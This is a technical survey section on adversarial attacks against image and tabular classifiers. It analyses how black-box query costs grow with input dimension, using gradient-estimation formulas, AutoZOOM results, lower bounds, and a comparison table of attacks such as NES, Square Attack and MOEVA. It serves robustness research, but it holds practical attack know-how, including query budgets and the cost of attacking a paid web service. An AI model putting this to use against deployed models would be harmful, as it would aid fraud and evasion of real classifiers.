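Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy ran CAA on more than 200 models in *Tabular Bench* (2024). For models with ordinary training, robustness against an attack that ignores the rules did not predict robustness against one that obeys them. Ranking models with an unmodified image attack can therefore favour the wrong ones.

They also added a malware dataset with 24,222 columns, about eight times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image. On it, CAA lowered TabNet's accuracy only from 99% to 97%, and the other networks' by at most one point. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. But MOEVA was limited to the same 10,000 queries per row as on the 28-column loan table, and on the botnet data a longer search broke RLN after the standard one had failed to. The malware result may therefore partly reflect a search that was too short for so many columns.

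## How the cost of an attack grows with the number of inputs

Whether 10,000 queries per row were too few for the malware table depends on how quickly the number of queries a search needs grows with the number of inputs, d. The common claim that black-box search takes many queries on images but few enough to be practical on tables relies on this growth being steep.

### Where the claim comes from

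Freiesleben noticed that research on attacks leans toward white-box methods, and that work on counterfactual explanations has the opposite mismatch. Developers who explain their own model's decisions have full access to it, yet most of the methods need only predictions. In a footnote, Freiesleben attributes both observations to two surveys from 2020 and says they give two reasons for the focus on white-box attacks, which are that full access leaves more to explore and "the computational problems of black-box attacks in high-dimensional use cases".

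The surveys support the first reason much better than the second. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list 28 attacks, of which 23 need white-box access, four are black-box and one works either way. They suggest that researchers prefer the white-box setting because it provides more information. They say that JSMA takes a lot of computation on big images, but JSMA is a white-box attack. They also rate the complexity of each attack from one to three stars, and the black-box attacks don't stand out. ZOO and the substitute attack, both black-box, get three stars, but so do the white-box attacks L-BFGS, DeepFool and C&W.

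*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews methods for explaining a model's decisions, not methods of attack. Of the 29 methods in its main table, ten need only predictions, nine need gradients, eight need the complete model and two can use either predictions or gradients, so the lean towards black-box methods is slight. The review attributes the heavy computation of the search to the fact that most methods solve a new optimisation problem for every row. It also describes a scaling problem on tables, where an early method ran a separate search for each value of each categorical column.

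Tu and colleagues, who design black-box attacks, blame the "curse of dimensionality" for the many queries that gradient estimation takes on large images. The mathematics behind their argument also shows when an attack should need fewer queries.

### How accurate an estimate from k directions is

Suppose an attacker measures the slope of the loss along k directions u₁ to uₖ, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. If g is the true gradient, the slope along uᵢ is uᵢ · g, and the natural estimate of the gradient is

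ĝ = Σ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ

This is the projection of g onto the space that the k directions span. The product ĝ · g equals Σ (uᵢ · g)², which is also the squared length of ĝ. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

cos = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) = ‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

With all d perpendicular directions, the estimate would be exact and the squared slopes would add up to ‖g‖². If the directions are random, each accounts for 1/d of that total on average, so k of them account for k/d. This gives

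cos ≈ √(k/d)

The toy model has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0.2), with a squared length of 5.29. These are its slopes along four perpendicular directions, each scaled to length 1:

| Signs of the direction | Slope | Squared slope | Share of 5.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 13.7% |
| (+, −, +, −) | 1.65 | 2.7225 | 51.5% |
| (+, +, −, −) | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.4% |
| (+, −, −, +) | 1.35 | 1.8225 | 34.5% |

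The first two rows are the directions from the NES example. Together they account for 65% of the total, so the cosine is 0.81, compared with 0.71 from the formula. With four inputs, the cosine depends heavily on which directions the attacker draws, but with 100 directions in a large photograph, it is rarely more than about 15% away from the formula's value.

Random directions in the space of a photograph's pixel values are nearly perpendicular. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) uses this fact to derive the same rate for training a network without a backward pass. With K random directions and W weights, the improvement from one training step grows with √K / √W.

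On a short input, random directions overlap, and the overlap wastes queries. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) derives the expected squared error of an estimate from s independent random directions in n dimensions. Relative to the squared length of the gradient, it is about

(1 − s/n)² + s/n

With 63 random directions and 63 inputs, the error in the estimated gradient is as large as the true gradient, and the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.71. With 63 perpendicular directions there would be no error. An attacker on tabular data should therefore use perpendicular directions, most simply by changing one input at a time.

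The next table applies the √(k/d) formula to several inputs. The last column counts two queries per input, as in ZOO's symmetric differences.

| Data | Input dimension d | Cosine with 100 directions | Directions for a cosine of 0.5 | Queries for the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 63 | 1 (63 are enough) | 16 | 126 |
| Adult | 105 | 0.98 | 27 | 210 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.36 | 196 | 1,568 |
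| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.18 | 768 | 6,144 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 0.06 | 6,056 | 48,444 |
| ImageNet photograph | 268,203 | 0.02 | 67,051 | 536,406 |

Attacking the photograph takes about 4,260 times as many queries as attacking the web address. These figures assume that the model is smooth and accepts small changes to every input, which is often false for tabular data.

The number of queries an attack needs grows in the same way when the attacker sees only labels. HopSkipJump estimates the normal to the decision boundary from B random probes. When the number of inputs d is much larger than B, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.8 × √(B/d). At the boundary, a label is therefore nearly as useful as a slope, and both become less useful as d grows.

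### Why a cosine of 0.02 can be enough

If the loss is roughly linear, moving a distance r along an estimate with cosine c has the same effect as moving c · r along the true gradient, so the attacker needs a change 1/c times as large as the smallest possible one. On the toy model, moving along the estimate with a cosine of 0.81 flips the class at an L2 distance of 0.19 instead of 0.152.

An attacker who can change the input by m times the smallest change that works can succeed with a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 1/m. This takes measurements along about d/m² directions, where d is the number of inputs. The attacker can measure these directions at one point or spread them over many small steps, as long as the gradient changes little along the way.

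Most black-box tests on photographs allow much larger changes than FGSM needs. FGSM needed an average change of 0.004 to fool Inception-v3, while most of the tests allowed 0.05, so m is about 12.5. The rule then gives about 1,700 directions, or 3,400 queries at two per direction. The rule was derived for L2 changes, but it holds approximately for L∞ if the derivatives follow a bell curve. In the 2018 test, NES averaged about 3,570 queries, with each failure counted as 10,000. The estimate is in the right range, though the close match is partly luck because photographs differ a lot in how easy they are to attack. Ilyas and colleagues reached the same conclusion experimentally when they fooled the network with mostly random signs.

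The rule also predicts when an attack on a photograph needs many directions. At ε = 0.01, m is only 2.5 and the attacker needs about 43,000 directions, which fits the sharp drop in NES's success rate that Moon and colleagues found at that budget. Adversarial training also increases the number of directions needed, because it brings the smallest successful change closer to the budget. On a table with 63 inputs, 63 directions are enough even if the budget is barely large enough for an attack to succeed.

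### Convergence rates

Optimisation theory describes the same growth for a complete search. Tu and colleagues cite the standard guarantee for minimising a convex loss with estimated gradients. After T steps, the gap between the current loss and the minimum is at most proportional to

√(d/T)

With exact gradients, the corresponding guarantee has no factor of d. An attacker without gradients needs about 4,260 times as many steps to keep the same guarantee when d grows from 63 to 268,203. Tu and colleagues add that the rate also holds for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

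Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* that the factor seems unavoidable in the worst case because a gradient contains d numbers and a query returns one. But they point out that a few hundred steps of a standard random-direction method can be enough to find an adversarial image.

The guarantee is pessimistic because it covers every function of a given smoothness, including the hardest ones, and because it measures progress towards the minimum of the loss. An attacker can stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which may happen long before the loss reaches its minimum.

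### The AutoZOOM test

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by running their AutoZOOM attack with and without a smaller search space. Until the attack first succeeds, it measures the slope along one random direction per step, which takes two queries. It then averages the slopes along several directions per step to shrink the change to the input, and they found little benefit beyond four directions. Their error analysis supports starting with one direction, because on a large image the estimate from a few directions is hardly more accurate than the estimate from one.

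The attack searches the smaller space for a short list of values, which a *decoder* turns into a full-size perturbation. The decoder is either bilinear enlargement, as in ZOO, or part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on separate images, so the training required no queries.

They attacked 50 images from each dataset, each time aiming for a chosen class, and counted the queries until the first success. The comparison below uses the autoencoder:

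| Data | Values in the full space | Values in the smaller space | Reduction in values | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 196 | 75% | 35–40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 94% | 35–40% |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | about 3,080 | 99% | at least 95% |

On ImageNet, the attack in the full space did not succeed within 200,000 queries, so the true saving is unknown. (The average of 13,525 queries in the smaller space is 93% below that limit, which doesn't quite match the reported 95%.)

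The last two columns would match if queries grew in proportion to the number of values searched, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the saving in queries was much smaller. One likely reason is that the smaller space leaves out some of the best directions, so the attacker has to make a larger change. The small images also needed few queries to begin with. The number of values searched mattered far more on ImageNet, where searching the full space was infeasible.

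The choice of method also affected the number of queries. On ImageNet, ZOO and AutoZOOM with plain enlargement searched spaces of the same reduced size, but ZOO averaged 2.2 million queries with a 76% success rate, while AutoZOOM averaged 14,229 and always succeeded. Most of the difference is probably because ZOO uses 256 queries to update 128 values, while AutoZOOM updates every value in the reduced space after two queries.

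### Effective dimension

A smaller search space helps only if it contains enough of the gradient. Let d′ be the number of values in the smaller space and ρ the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within it. The cosine after k directions is then about

√(ρ · k / d′)

This is better than √(k/d) when ρ > d′/d. A randomly chosen smaller space contains a share of d′/d on average, so it gives no improvement.

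A 32 × 32 color perturbation has 3,072 values, 1.15% of the number in the full photograph. If these perturbations, once enlarged, contained 20% of the gradient's squared length, an estimate from 100 directions would have a cosine of 0.08 with the true gradient instead of 0.02. On the toy model, changing x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, and likewise x₃ and x₄, halves the number of values but keeps only 14% of the squared length, because x₁ and x₂ have weights of opposite sign. That is why the smallest change grew so much in the ZOO example.

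*Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes the same effect in estimating gradients to train a network. Most of the true gradient lay in a small subspace, and restricting the random guesses to it greatly reduced their variance. The estimates were more biased when the subspace did not contain the gradient. These results support the principle but don't show how much an attacker can save.

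Yue and colleagues define effective dimension differently, by how sharply the loss curves. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the strength of the curvature along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. The effective dimension is

ED_α = the largest value, over all inputs x, of Σ σᵢ^α

The exponent α depends on the algorithm and is 1 for a standard random-direction method. ED₁ is d times the strength of the curvature if the curvature is equally strong in every direction, and much smaller if it is strong in only a few.

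Suppose the i-th singular value is 1/i. The singular values then sum to 4.7 for the web address's 63 inputs and to 13.1 for the photograph's 268,203. The photograph has about 4,260 times as many inputs as the web address, but less than three times its effective dimension. If the singular values shrink faster than 1/i, the sum stays below a fixed limit however many inputs there are.

Yue and colleagues prove that for convex quadratic functions, the number of queries depends on ED₁ instead of d. The result is harder to apply to attacks. Their examples of fast-shrinking curvature come from fitting models to MNIST, not from changing a model's input. For general non-convex functions, the bound still includes a term that grows with d, though that term matters less as the required precision increases. The proofs also require smooth second derivatives, which decision trees don't have.

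Garcia and colleagues suggest that having fewer dimensions to search is only part of the benefit of attacking in a smaller space. In their experiments, label-only attacks in such a space produced images up to twice as close to the real data by their measure. They argue that these attacks find the model's ordinary mistakes on plausible images instead of unnatural noise.

### Lower bounds on queries

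A convergence rate guarantees that a certain number of queries is enough, while a lower bound is a number that every attacker needs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker asks the model for labels, then must choose a change for every possible input without further queries. The *query complexity* is the fewest queries that let the attacker cause at least half the error a white-box attacker could, for at least 99% of training sets.

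Their main bound comes from counting. Each answer is yes or no, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases. Let p be the largest share of possible trained models that any single plan of changes works against, and let κ be the allowed probability of failure. The attacker then needs at least

log₂((1 − κ) / p)

queries. If no plan works against more than one model in a million and κ is 0.01, that is about 20 queries.

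Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to two artificial tasks. In the first, a network with quadratic units separates points on two spheres, and the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to d. The second uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the class of the closest training example, on inputs with only two dimensions. An attacker who wants to come close to the white-box result still needs queries in proportion to the number of training examples, because the boundary in one region depends only on the training points nearby, and queries there give no information about the rest of the boundary.

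A model that makes many local decisions on a large table could therefore take many queries to attack, even if the table has only ten columns. The bound applies to an attacker who wants adversarial changes for the whole data distribution, as in a substitute attack. A fraudster with one application needs to find only the part of the decision boundary near that application. Głuch and Urbanke mention this case as a separate question, which their bound does not answer.

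The lower bound for recovering every sign of the gradient has a similar limit, since SignHunter usually succeeds long before it knows them all.

### Costs that the input dimension does not determine

The time an attack takes depends on the number of queries and on how long each one takes. A web service that answers ten queries per second would need about 15 hours for the 536,406 queries of one full gradient on a photograph, and 13 seconds for the 126 queries on the web address. At Clarifai's old price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the photograph would cost $1,287 and the web address 30 cents. On the attacker's own computer, the difference in time is usually larger, because each query to a large image network also takes longer.

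Batches shorten the time, as they did for ZOO on MNIST, but only when the queries don't depend on one another's answers.

White-box attacks mostly don't need more passes through the model for a larger image. JSMA is an exception in the total computation it needs, because it searches over pairs of inputs.

On tables, the rules and column types can matter more than d. A rule that ties two columns together can make every single-column change invalid, so the attacker has to change two at once. The graph-search example has 186 numeric columns with 150 values each, which gives about 382 million possible two-column changes. Genetic search avoids listing the combinations, but it needs thousands of queries even when the row has only 28 columns. Decision trees have no usable slopes, so the √(k/d) formula doesn't apply to them.

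### The attacks side by side

The table collects the main cases from the earlier sections. Times for images are per image. Times for tabular data are per row, estimated from the run time for a batch, and success rates for tabular data are the share of correctly classified rows that the attack made the model misclassify. The loan, botnet and malware results are for the network TabNet. A dash means no time or query count was available.

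| Attack | Access | Data and goal | Queries or passes | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | ImageNet, any wrong class | 2 passes | 0.08 s | 90% |
| PGD | white-box | ImageNet, any wrong class | 40 passes | – | 99.9% |
| JSMA | white-box | MNIST, chosen class | about 176 passes | under 1 s | 97.1% |
| C&W | white-box | MNIST, any wrong class | about 2,000 passes per value of c | 29 s | 100% |
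| Feature matching | white-box | ImageNet, guide's class | about 1,000 passes | – | 95% |
| Substitute with FGSM | labels | MNIST, any wrong class | about 4,800 queries, once | 6.2 min, once | 40.6% |
| Finite differences, groups of 8 | scores | MNIST, any wrong class | 8,000 queries | 0.43 s | 98.4% |
| ZOO | scores | ImageNet, any wrong class | about 384,000 queries | 20 min | 88.9% |
| NES | scores | ImageNet, any wrong class | 1,735 queries | – | 77.8% |
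| Bandit | scores | ImageNet, any wrong class | 1,117 queries | – | 95.4% |
| Square Attack | scores | ImageNet, any wrong class | 197 queries | – | 99.7% |
| GenAttack | scores | ImageNet, chosen class | 11,081 queries | – | 100% |
| NES, label-only | labels | ImageNet, chosen class | 2.7 million queries | – | 90% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 1,000 queries | – | about 70% |
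| HopSkipJump | labels | German Credit, 61 inputs | – | – | 100% |
| CAPGD | white-box | Loans, 28 columns | about 40 passes | 0.004 s | 91% |
| MOEVA | scores | Loans, 28 columns | about 10,000 queries | 0.07 s | 99% |
| Graph search | scores | Loans, 28 columns | – | 0.75 s | 27% |
| CAPGD | white-box | Botnet traffic, 756 columns | about 40 passes | 0.02 s | 0% |
| MOEVA | scores | Botnet traffic, 756 columns | about 10,000 queries | 0.4 s | 100% |
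| CAA | white-box | Malware, 24,222 columns | about 10,000 queries | – | 2% |

The attacks had different stopping rules, budgets, models and hardware, so only large differences between their results are informative. Even so, the four score-based attacks that aimed for any wrong class on ImageNet took between 197 and about 384,000 queries, although their inputs had the same dimension.

Square Attack needs 197 queries on a photograph, about a fiftieth of the 10,000 that MOEVA makes on a loan application. At 20 milliseconds per query, though, Square Attack takes about 4 seconds, while MOEVA takes about 0.07 seconds per row against a small network, using 32 processor cores.

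Of these experiments, only the AutoZOOM test changed the number of searched values while keeping the images and the network the same. Nobody has run a similar test of MOEVA on wide tables. If MOEVA's queries had to grow in proportion to the number of columns, as in the worst-case theory, 10,000 queries for 28 columns would become about 8.7 million for the malware data.
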